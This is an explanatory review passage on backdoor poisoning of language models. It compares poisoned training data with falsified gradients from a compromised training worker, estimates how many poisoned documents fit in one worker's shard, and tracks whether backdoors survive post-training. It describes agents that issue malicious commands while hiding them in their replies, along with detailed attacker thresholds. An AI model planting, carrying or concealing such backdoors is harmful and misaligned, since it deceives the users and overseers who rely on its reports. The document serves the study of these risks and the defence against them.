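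A smaller fine-tuning study supports the original result. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Their backdoor was meant to make a model answer unsafe requests, although no training example contained a harmful answer. In the Llama models, attack success rose steeply and levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size.

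At a larger scale, *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models with deliberately planted language-switching backdoors. The triggers still worked after training on trillions of tokens, even though the model saw each poisoned example only once. This shows that a backdoor can survive heavy dilution, but *Gaperon* used 25,600 examples for each trigger, about a hundred times the number in question, and did not look for the minimum.

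*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. It used a backdoored agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Under a certain condition, the agent issued a malicious command along with the one the user wanted, and did not mention the malicious command in its reply. This is harder to learn than producing gibberish, because the model also has to do the ordinary task correctly.

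The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered tests, which happened in 63 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

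These runs support the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Success rose steadily with the number but not with the share. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by share, the backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs with 25% to 35% poison, but in only 6 of 17 runs with 35% to 45%.

Pallakonda and colleagues' evidence on dilution is weaker, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, while Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in their fine-tuning tests. The poison also made up a far larger part of the data than it would in pretraining. Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on luck. In one case, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore decline to give a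 probability of success for any particular number of examples.

Clean data kept the backdoor hidden in these experiments. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 misfired that rarely. An attacker poisoning pretraining data would not have this problem, because clean text there outweighs the poison by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

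Fine-tuning thresholds therefore range from about 50 examples to about 1,000. The harder behaviour may explain the gap, but these experiments can't isolate its effect. Pallakonda and colleagues also used a different model, showed it every example twice, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and set a stricter standard for success. In the GPT-3.5 tests, changing only the learning rate moved the threshold more than fourfold.

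The only comparable figure for an agent poisoned in pretraining is much less favourable to the attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. After clean post-training, the model issued the malicious command for only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This was a single run, however. The poisoned documents were also only about 200 tokens each, so together they held about as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments.

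There is good evidence that clean data does little to dilute a backdoor. The figure of 250 documents was measured for one simple behaviour, and a useful backdoor in an agent may well take ten times as many or more.

### The same documents on one worker

All these experiments put the poison into a dataset. A compromised worker that substitutes examples puts it into one shard. Under plain averaging this makes no difference to the model. Suppose that each of N workers processes b examples in a step, and write ∇ℓ(x_ij) for the gradient of the loss on example j at worker i. The all-reduce then returns:

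g = (1/N) Σ_i [(1/b) Σ_j ∇ℓ(x_ij)] = (1/(Nb)) Σ_i Σ_j ∇ℓ(x_ij)

The right-hand side is an average over every example in the batch, so it stays the same if examples move from one worker to another. If workers 1 and 4 in the earlier four-worker case swapped examples, their gradients would become −3 and −2 instead of −2 and −3, and the average would still be −2.5. In a real run, the only change would be tiny rounding differences from adding the same numbers in a different order.

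This equality holds only if each worker processes the same amount of text per step and the workers average after every step. Federated clients usually average less often, so their results depend on which examples are on the same client. The equality also fails if the operator caps the size of each worker's gradient, because the cap shrinks a poisoned example's contribution by an amount that depends on what else the same worker processed.

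Where the conditions hold, the published figures give the share of its own data that one worker would have to replace. The 13-billion run used 260 billion tokens. Divided equally among 1,000 workers, that is 260 million tokens per shard. The 250 poisoned documents hold 420,000 tokens, or about 0.16% of one shard. The same calculation for the other sizes, at the standard 20 tokens per weight, gives:

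| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of all text | As a share of one of 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 3.5% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 1.05% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.16% |

The figures in the last column fall as models grow, because each worker processes more text while the number of poisoned documents stays the same. With 100 workers instead of 1,000, the figure for the largest model would be 0.016%. Uncertainty about the number of poisoned documents needed matters little here, because even if a harder behaviour needed 2,500 documents of the same length, they would fill only 1.6% of a shard in the 13-billion run.

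This is arithmetic on published results, and no experiment in the work described so far has confirmed it. Souly and colleagues scattered their poison through the whole dataset, and neither they nor the other studies that counted poisoned examples report a run that confined it to one worker. The closest evidence is from the federated experiments, where single clients trained on poisoned data, but those clients mostly trained separately between rounds of averaging.

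The outcome should still be the same in a data centre, because a worker processes its shard over the whole run. Documents at random positions in one shard therefore reach the model at about the same pace as documents at random positions in the full dataset. The density effect in the Pythia tests would hardly arise, since one of 1,000 workers handles about one example in a batch of 1,024, while the lowest density in those tests was 10% of a batch, or about 100 examples.

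The comparison is less reliable if the attacker controls the worker for only part of the run. The poisoned documents would then arrive in one stretch, and the fine-tuning tests suggest that their effect would depend on the learning rate during that stretch and on how much clean training followed.

A compromised worker also has an advantage over an outsider who poisons web pages, because it substitutes its examples after the developer has fixed the dataset and so skips collection and filtering. In its summary, Anthropic argues that the main limit on attackers was always the difficulty of getting any of their text into the training data, rather than the number of examples. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in the comments of a web page has about a 0.13% chance of passing through collection and filtering into the final dataset.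 At that rate, an outsider would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages to have 250 included. The paper's own range, which allows for a lower chance, is 100,000 to a million pages, and it describes this as feasible with automated commenting. To compromise a worker, however, an attacker must first break into the cluster, which is presumably much harder than posting comments.

The small number of documents applies only to backdoors. An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse faces a different relationship, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured in pretraining runs of their own. They compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power of the share of poisoned data, ε:

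Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Both C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. The share of poisoned data does matter here. The researchers used larger shares than backdoor studies do, to see general damage. A worker among 1,000 can't raise ε above 0.1% by substituting examples, even if it poisons its entire shard. But if gradients are combined by a plain average, the same worker could ruin the model in a single step by sending a false gradient.

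## Whether poisoned data can do what a false gradient can

A false gradient can ruin a model in one step because it need not come from any training example. A worker that computes correctly on poisoned examples can report only the gradients those examples produce. Researchers disagree about how much this limit protects a model, partly because they have compared attackers with different goals and access.

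### Two nested sets

If the model has d weights, a worker that tampers can send any list of d numbers, so its choices fill the whole space of such lists, written ℝ^d. A worker that substitutes examples has a smaller set to choose from:

{gradients of valid examples at the current weights} ⊆ ℝ^d

A tampering worker can directly send any gradient that a poisoned example would produce, so tampering is at least as powerful as poisoning when both attackers have the same knowledge and can act equally often.

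The one-weight model from the earlier example shows which gradients lie outside the smaller set. Its gradient is (w·x − y)·x, and w starts at 1. If valid inputs x lie between 0 and 2 and valid answers y between 0 and 4, a valid example's gradient lies between −4 and 4. The three honest workers' gradients add up to −7, so worker 4 would have to contribute more than 7 to turn the average positive. The most it can contribute with valid data is 4, which gives an average of −0.75 and moves the weight to 1.075 instead of 1.25. Bad data can therefore slow this step but can't reverse it, whereas the false gradient of 27 from the earlier example would lower the weight to 0.5.

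More poisoned data can compensate for this limit. If a fifth worker joins and also contributes 4, the average becomes +0.2 and the weight starts to fall. Lu, Kamath and Yu found a similar threshold for several popular types of model. Poisoned data could produce certain target weights only when it made up more than a calculable share of the training data.

Data also restrict a gradient's direction. Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the prediction error times the input (x₁, x₂). If inputs can't be negative, as with the brightness of a pixel, the gradient's two entries have the same sign or at least one is zero, so no single example gives (1, −1). Two examples together can, since (2, 0) and (0, −2) average to (1, −1). A worker that processes many examples per step can therefore produce gradients that no single example can.

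Shejwalkar and colleagues give an even simpler example, the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, but an attacker who writes the gradient directly can set it to any value.

For a language model, text can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible gradients. In the small model of Avesani and colleagues, each GPU's gradient takes up about 256 megabytes, while the 65,536 tokens behind it would fit in about 128 kilobytes, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The gradient has room for about 2,000 times as much information as the text, so there are far more possible gradients than texts to produce them.

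But an attacker wants a result, such as a useless model or a backdoor, and many sequences of gradients may lead to it. The nested sets show that tampering is at least as powerful as poisoning, but not how much more an attacker can achieve with it.

### A proof that the two are equivalent

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one class of systems an attacker can reach essentially the same final models by either route. The class is personalised federated learning, in which each user n trains a personal model θ_n on their own data D_n, and all users share a common model ρ. Training minimises:

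Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + Σ R(ρ, θ_n)

L_n measures how badly a user's model fits that user's data. R penalises the distance between the personal and the common model, for example as λ‖ρ − θ_n‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each user reports the gradient of R with respect to ρ, which for this penalty is 2λ(ρ − θ_n).

A user's data affect this report only through the personal model θ_n. Any vector is the correct report for some θ_n, so every false gradient is what an honest user with that personal model would report. The remaining question is whether some dataset would lead the system to learn that model.

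A learning guarantee ensures that one does. Farhadkhani and colleagues call it local PAC* learning, after the "probably approximately correct" framework. Under this guarantee, a user who provides enough consistent examples gets the personal model they want, whatever data the other users supply. More precisely, for any error ε and failure probability δ, enough examples generated by one model must bring the user's personal model within ε of that model with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed may depend on the other users' data.

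The theorem assumes this guarantee, a constant learning rate and one of three standard penalties. It also assumes that every user's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Let θ† be any target for the common model ρ. A user can bring ρ to θ† with false gradients that converge to a fixed vector if and only if, for every ε > 0, some dataset from that user would bring ρ to within ε of θ†.

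Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that the guarantee holds for least-squares linear regression and logistic regression if users' inputs are bounded and vary in every direction. In their test on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, 2,000 poisoned examples were effective against 60,000 honest ones.

The theorem puts no general limit on how many examples the poisoner needs. In linear regression, one example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users N and its answer in proportion to N², so a basic check for outliers could catch it. With inputs of ordinary size, the number of examples the poisoner needs grows as N².

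Several premises fail for a language model. Its loss is not convex. Deep networks also generally lack the property that Farhadkhani and colleagues used to prove the learning guarantee, because swapping two neurons changes the weights without changing what the network computes. No amount of data can therefore single out one correct set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that their theory still covers the last layer if all the other layers stay fixed, but pretraining changes every layer.

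The training setup differs too. Workers in a data centre have no personal models, and they report the gradient of the loss on their text. They process a fixed number of examples per step, so a poisoner can't keep adding data until the guarantee applies. The learning rate usually changes during the run, and training stops long before the weights converge to a minimum.

The theorem doesn't settle whether poisoned text is weaker than a false gradient for language models. It also concerns an attacker who wants one exact set of weights, which is far more than a backdoor requires.

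### What changes under robust aggregation

The 2022 theorem assumes that the server simply adds up the users' gradients. Later work compared the two routes under robust aggregation.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against arbitrary gradients is excessive if the real threat is bad data. Suppose that f of n workers are malicious, with f below n/2. Even if those workers only poison their data, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of:

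(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

Here ζ² measures how much honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A version of the trimmed mean achieves the same order when malicious workers can send anything, so this defence against false gradients is also about as good as any defence against poisoned data can be. The result covers some non-convex losses, but not language models in general. If a data centre shuffles its data, ζ is close to zero, so this term nearly disappears for both attacks.

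That comparison concerns how well the model fits the honest workers' data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines performance on new examples and finds a gap between the two attacks. It measures how far the loss on any test example can move when one honest training example changes, since a model that reacts strongly to single examples may generalise poorly. For convex losses and one strong aggregation rule, poisoned data add instability of the order f/(n − f), while false gradients add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) if a third or more of the workers are malicious.

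With one malicious worker among 1,000, the bound for poisoned data is about 0.001 and the upper bound for false gradients is about 0.032, ignoring constant factors. False gradients could therefore be about 30 times worse, but nobody has proved that they are. In simulations with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that false gradients did more harm than the worst-case poisoned data for every number of malicious workers from one to seven.

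They give two reasons for the gap. Poisoned gradients still come from a smooth loss function, which restricts how they can vary, and a poisoner must choose a dataset before training starts. The second restriction doesn't apply to a compromised worker that substitutes examples during training, so its power is somewhere between that of the two attackers in their analysis.

### Equal access at every step

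Bouaziz and colleagues removed this difference in timing and tested neural networks, which the equivalence theorem does not cover. Both kinds of attacker saw the current weights at every step, knew the optimiser and the aggregation rule, and had a separate set of images similar to the training data, but could not see the other examples in the batch. At each step, the attacker added either false gradients or poisoned images, which made up 1% to 48% of the batch. The main experiments required every poisoned image to be a valid picture with a valid label.

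The networks sorted photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers took three known false-gradient attacks and tried to imitate each one with images. They ran every setting four times. With 1% of the batch malicious and a plain average, a small convolutional network gave these results:

| Optimiser | False gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
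| Plain gradient descent | All three attacks cut accuracy to about 10% | One attack ruined three of four runs; the other two at most slowed training slightly |
| Adam | All three attacks cut accuracy to about 10% | Accuracy stayed at about 66%, against 67% without an attack |

Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first time that poisoned data reduced a neural network to guessing, but they conclude that poisoned data were less effective overall than false gradients. As one would expect from the nested sets, the poisoning attacks weakened as the rules for a valid image became stricter, for instance when images had to stay close to real photographs.

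The Adam results matter more for language models, which developers usually train with Adam or a close relative. Adam rescales each step using its record of past gradients, so poisoned images could not throw the weights off abruptly. When they made up 20% of the batch, the network still reached 61% to 63% accuracy, although it needed 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four. False gradients ruined the model under Adam with 1% of the batch. The gap between the two attacks was therefore widest in the setting closest to practice.

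Data poisoners rarely have this kind of access, and Bouaziz and colleagues call their set-up impractical for now. The set-up is more plausible for a compromised training worker, though time would be a greater obstacle than access. Finding the images took so much computation that the researchers used only small models and datasets, and a worker in a synchronised run would have to finish the search without delaying the others.

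They did not test text. Approaching a given gradient is harder with text, because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can only replace a token with another token. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) later tried indirect poisoning on language models they pretrained from scratch. With less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, the models learned a secret response to a secret prompt, and their benchmark scores did not fall. The secret never appeared in the training text. Poisoned text can thus teach a behaviour that no training example displays, but *Winter Soldier* does not address whether such text can wreck a language model as a false gradient can.

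*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) restricted the attacker further, to changing the labels on existing images. In small networks protected by a trimmed mean or a median, this reduced accuracy almost as much as a well-known false-gradient attack did. The attacker again saw the gradients at every step, and changed at least 5% of the labels in each batch. For a fixed number of changed labels, the harm was often greater when the attacker could choose them from a larger part of the batch. A single worker can choose only from its own small part, which puts it at a disadvantage.

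### Realistic attackers in federated learning

The best-known comparison of the two routes under realistic conditions is older. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. To alter updates, an attacker has to break into each phone, so they allowed at most 0.01% of the clients. To poison data, the attacker only has to change what is stored on the phone, so they allowed 0.1%. With a plain average, the accuracy of the shared model was:

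| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On FEMNIST, altered updates did five times the damage of poisoned data with a tenth of the clients. This was partly because the attackers who altered updates saw the current model whenever the server selected one of their clients, and adapted to it, while the data poisoners prepared their examples once, without access to the model.

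Each poisoner could hold up to 100 times as much data as an average client. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence. Data-centre training already has such a limit, because every worker processes the same number of examples per step. In federations of up to about 100 organisations, which resemble a data centre more closely than a billion phones do, poisoned data had no effect even when updates were combined by a plain average.

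These results don't apply to backdoors. The attacks, like those of Bouaziz and colleagues, were untargeted, meaning that they aimed to lower accuracy on all inputs. Honest gradients counteract that kind of damage but do little against a backdoor. A share of poison that lowers a model's accuracy by two points, or not at all, may therefore still be more than enough to plant a backdoor, as the 250-document result suggests. The figures do support the claim that, when updates are simply averaged, an attacker who wants to ruin a model does much better with false updates than with poisoned data.

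### Power, ease and visibility

Claims that one route is "stronger" often run together what an attacker can achieve, what the attack requires and how suspicious it looks.

Gradient tampering can produce more outcomes than data poisoning. Its advantage is clearest when the attacker wants to ruin the model, and is probably smaller for a backdoor. In the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, poisoned data supplied the direction of the update, and falsifying the update only increased its length. If a few hundred poisoned documents on one worker are enough to plant a backdoor, the extra length mainly makes the attack faster. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two methods for planting backdoors during language-model pretraining.

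Poisoning data usually requires less access and less skill than sending a false gradient. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker sending false updates would have to buy and unlock devices, at about $25 each, or gain control of other people's, and might then need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The difference is smaller inside a data centre, where both attackers have already broken in, but an attacker who substitutes data still needs to control only the source of the examples. For a simple backdoor, the attacker can write those examples without knowing anything about gradients. However, poison recalculated at every step, as in the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, takes more skill and computation than the false gradient it imitates.

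Whether tampering or poisoning looks more like honest work depends on what the defender can examine. If the defender sees only gradients, tampering isn't necessarily easier to spot, because the attacker can choose a false gradient that resembles the honest ones. A valid training example can also produce an unusual gradient. When Bouaziz and colleagues used Multi-Krum with 1% or 5% of the batch poisoned, it rejected nearly all the images made to imitate two of the three gradient attacks, but accepted more than 90% of those that imitated the third.

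A defender who can repeat the calculation can usually tell the two attacks apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a data poisoner can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every step followed the rules, which someone who sends false gradients generally can't do. In federated learning, the poisoner can also claim that the data are genuine, and no record exists to disprove this. In a data centre, the owner's record exposes substituted examples. It does not expose upstream poisoning, but the poisoned text remains in the dataset, where the developer can look for it.

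## Whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor helps an attacker only if it still works when the developer releases the model. If the attacker loses control of the worker partway through the run, the model trains on clean text for the rest of pretraining. Post-training then turns the base model, which only continues text, into an assistant or an agent. A backdoor may survive the clean pretraining but not post-training, or the reverse.

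A backdoor may fade during later training on clean text, because that training keeps changing the weights, including some that the backdoor depends on. The fading is a side effect, since clean text does little to counteract the backdoor directly.

### More clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured this fading in Pythia, the open model that they taught to switch from English to German. They resumed training from the midpoint of its original run, added poison until the backdoor worked almost every time, and then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how many batches had contained poison and how much each had held. They tried only three mixtures, and one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They therefore drew no general rule about which mixtures make a backdoor last.

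In a second test they poisoned five batches close to the end of Pythia's run and used clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps that remained. Success fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps t, with a and b as constants:

attack success rate ≈ a − b·log t

On such a curve, success falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so each further reduction takes far more training than the last. But the curve covers less than 1% of the length of Pythia's full run, and the pattern may not hold over longer training.

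Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched languages in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These misfires soon became rare, which makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Souly and colleagues count this as an advantage of poisoning earlier in the run.

Enough clean data can remove a backdoor almost completely, at least in fine-tuning. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the attack's success rate close to zero, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

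A worker that stays compromised until the end of pretraining keeps supplying poison, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive a stretch of clean pretraining. An attacker who loses control of the worker halfway through a long run would need the backdoor to last for tens of thousands of clean steps, many more than the Pythia tests covered.

### From base model to assistant

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that the backdoors could survive later safety training. They lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in writing before answering. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that these backdoors came from a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. The experiment could not show whether a little poison in the pretraining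 text would last as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested that directly. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Clean post-training followed in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers. The researchers tried four attacks:

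| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

"Persisted" here means only that the model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. The fourth attack may have failed because safety training targets that behaviour. The trigger still often made these models incoherent, so the poison had some remaining effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, and leave open whether a more capable model would keep it.

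The gibberish backdoor also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is one million tokens, or 1% of each worker's share if 1,000 workers split a run of this length equally. A single worker could therefore supply enough poison for this simple backdoor to remain in the finished assistant.

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with the language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The test favoured the defender, because the examples trained the model against the exact behaviour the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't deliberately choose such examples, though ordinary safety training may happen to cover the behaviour. Souly and colleagues say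 they have not tested realistic post-training.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu and colleagues extended the test to agents in October 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then put them through three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing command-line tasks correctly. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a malicious command.

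The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary piece of text that could appear naturally in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. For each test prompt, the model made 32 attempts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the malicious command, and the share of all single attempts that did, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned:

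| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, which often differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure. The figures come from the more effective of two styles of poisoned document, and with the other style, no average exceeded 3.2% at the end of training.

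Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But an attacker who wants to reach one particular machine may get only a few chances, so the single-attempt figure is more informative in that case.

The two measures together also show that success was concentrated on certain prompts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

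1 − (1 − p)^32

For the rare string, where p is 1.8%, this gives 44%, but the observed figure was 10.5%. The backdoor therefore worked repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger, the same calculation gives 97%, but the observed figure was 52%.

Post-training did not weaken the backdoor overall. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success with the ordinary trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump after fine-tuning to the test's conversation format, in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. A base model has not yet learned this format, so it seldom displays the backdoor. A developer who tested only the base model would probably underestimate the backdoor.

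Ordinary tests of the finished agent would not reveal the backdoor either. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

The headline results required poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is the entire shard of one worker among 1,000. Hu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with only 16 data-parallel workers, so the same amount of poison would have filled 1.6% of one worker's shard.

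With less poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared. For the 4-billion model and the rare string, the researchers made one run at each rate on the same 100 billion tokens:

| Poisoned share of tokens | Share of one of 1,000 shards | At least once in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise in the last row to chance. They also trained models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, in proportion to model size, with only 250 poisoned documents. None of these models ever issued the malicious command after post-training, although 250 documents had been enough for the gibberish backdoor. But these documents were much shorter, so the models saw only about an eighth as much poisoned text.

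The number of documents doesn't explain all of the results, and the rise with model size in the main experiment doesn't hold in every comparison. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% after training on 40 billion tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8% after training on 100 billion. The extra clean text may have diluted the poison, or the difference may be luck, since each figure comes from one run.

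### Why larger models kept less in another study

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the July 2026 study of planted web comments, found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect. The poison promoted one company or product over a rival, without any trigger. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes and gave them the same supervised fine-tuning. They then tested how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement in favour of the promoted name than to the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the preference rose by the following amounts over a clean model:

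| Model size (weights) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The amount of poisoned text can't explain this decline. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest was trained on roughly 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest, yet it retained less of the effect.

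The result does not contradict the agent study, because the two measured different things. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may shift it back. Those conversations are less likely to affect a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The agent's fine-tuning also taught it to issue commands, which the backdoor needed in order to work, so the backdoor succeeded more often after this stage. Fine-tuning gave the preference no comparable help.

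The absence of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences, which also had no trigger, persisted in models of up to 7 billion weights, even after DPO. Their models differed in training length and fine-tuning data, and either could matter. The model sizes in the comments study and the agent study also barely overlap. The comments study tested models only up to 1.3 billion weights, while the agent backdoor became strong only at 1.7 billion and above.

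Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of model size. Larger models were more likely to repeat confidential prompts, but the other three attacks showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter model, but acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this. They also acknowledge that the effect of "midtraining", a phase after pretraining in which developers give extra weight to high-quality text, is unknown.

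### Whether a false gradient lasts longer

All these experiments used data poisoning. Later training starts from the model's current weights, however the backdoor got there, so gradient tampering can produce a more durable backdoor than data poisoning only by using gradients that the poisoned examples would not have produced.

There is some evidence from small federated models that a backdoor can survive later training. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) counted how many rounds it took, after the attacker left, for a backdoor's accuracy to fall below 50%. In a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, a backdoor lasted 11 rounds if it came from ordinary training on poisoned data and 67 if it came from altered updates. Over ten tasks with text and images, *Neurotoxin* reports that altering the updates usually made backdoors last two to five times as long.

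This is close to a comparison under equal conditions, since both attackers used the same poisoned data and the server capped the length of every update. But the largest model had only 120 million weights, and the attacker took part in at least 40 rounds, usually as one of ten clients. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *BackFed* that the evaluation used the same dataset to plant the backdoor and to test it.

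Dao and colleagues built a benchmark to make such comparisons fairer. It includes seven attacks that poison data and seven that alter training or updates, and it follows the model for 300 rounds after the attack stops. They found that how long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on whether malicious clients share one dataset, which earlier comparisons had largely ignored. The benchmark's models have fewer than 20 million weights, and the attacker controls 10% of the clients, so its results would be weak evidence about an attack by one worker among 1,000.

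For language-model pretraining, no published study appears to compare how long the two kinds of backdoor last. The closest evidence on tampering and post-training is the pipeline attack by Ersoy and colleagues, which inserted a backdoor that partly survived later safety training. When they changed the weights all at once at the start of fine-tuning instead of gradually, safety training erased the backdoor. Timing therefore mattered for altered weights, as it did for poisoned data in tests by Souly and colleagues.

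## What hardware attestation proves about a worker

Hardware attestation lets a developer check a machine before giving it any work, which could keep a compromised worker out of the run. The machine's chip signs a statement, and the developer compares it with the expected values. Because the evidence comes from the hardware, an intruder who controls the operating system can't simply make it up.

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. On servers this is often a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running in memory that the processor encrypts. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Attestation identifies the software that started inside the isolated area, and the isolation should keep outsiders from changing it afterwards.

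### From a key in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA has published few details of how this works on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting the messages between the GPU and its driver. It has five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. A chain of certificates connects the key to NVIDIA's root certificate, which lets a stranger confirm that the GPU is genuine.
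2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It also measures the firmware, which means computing a hash that would change if the code changed.
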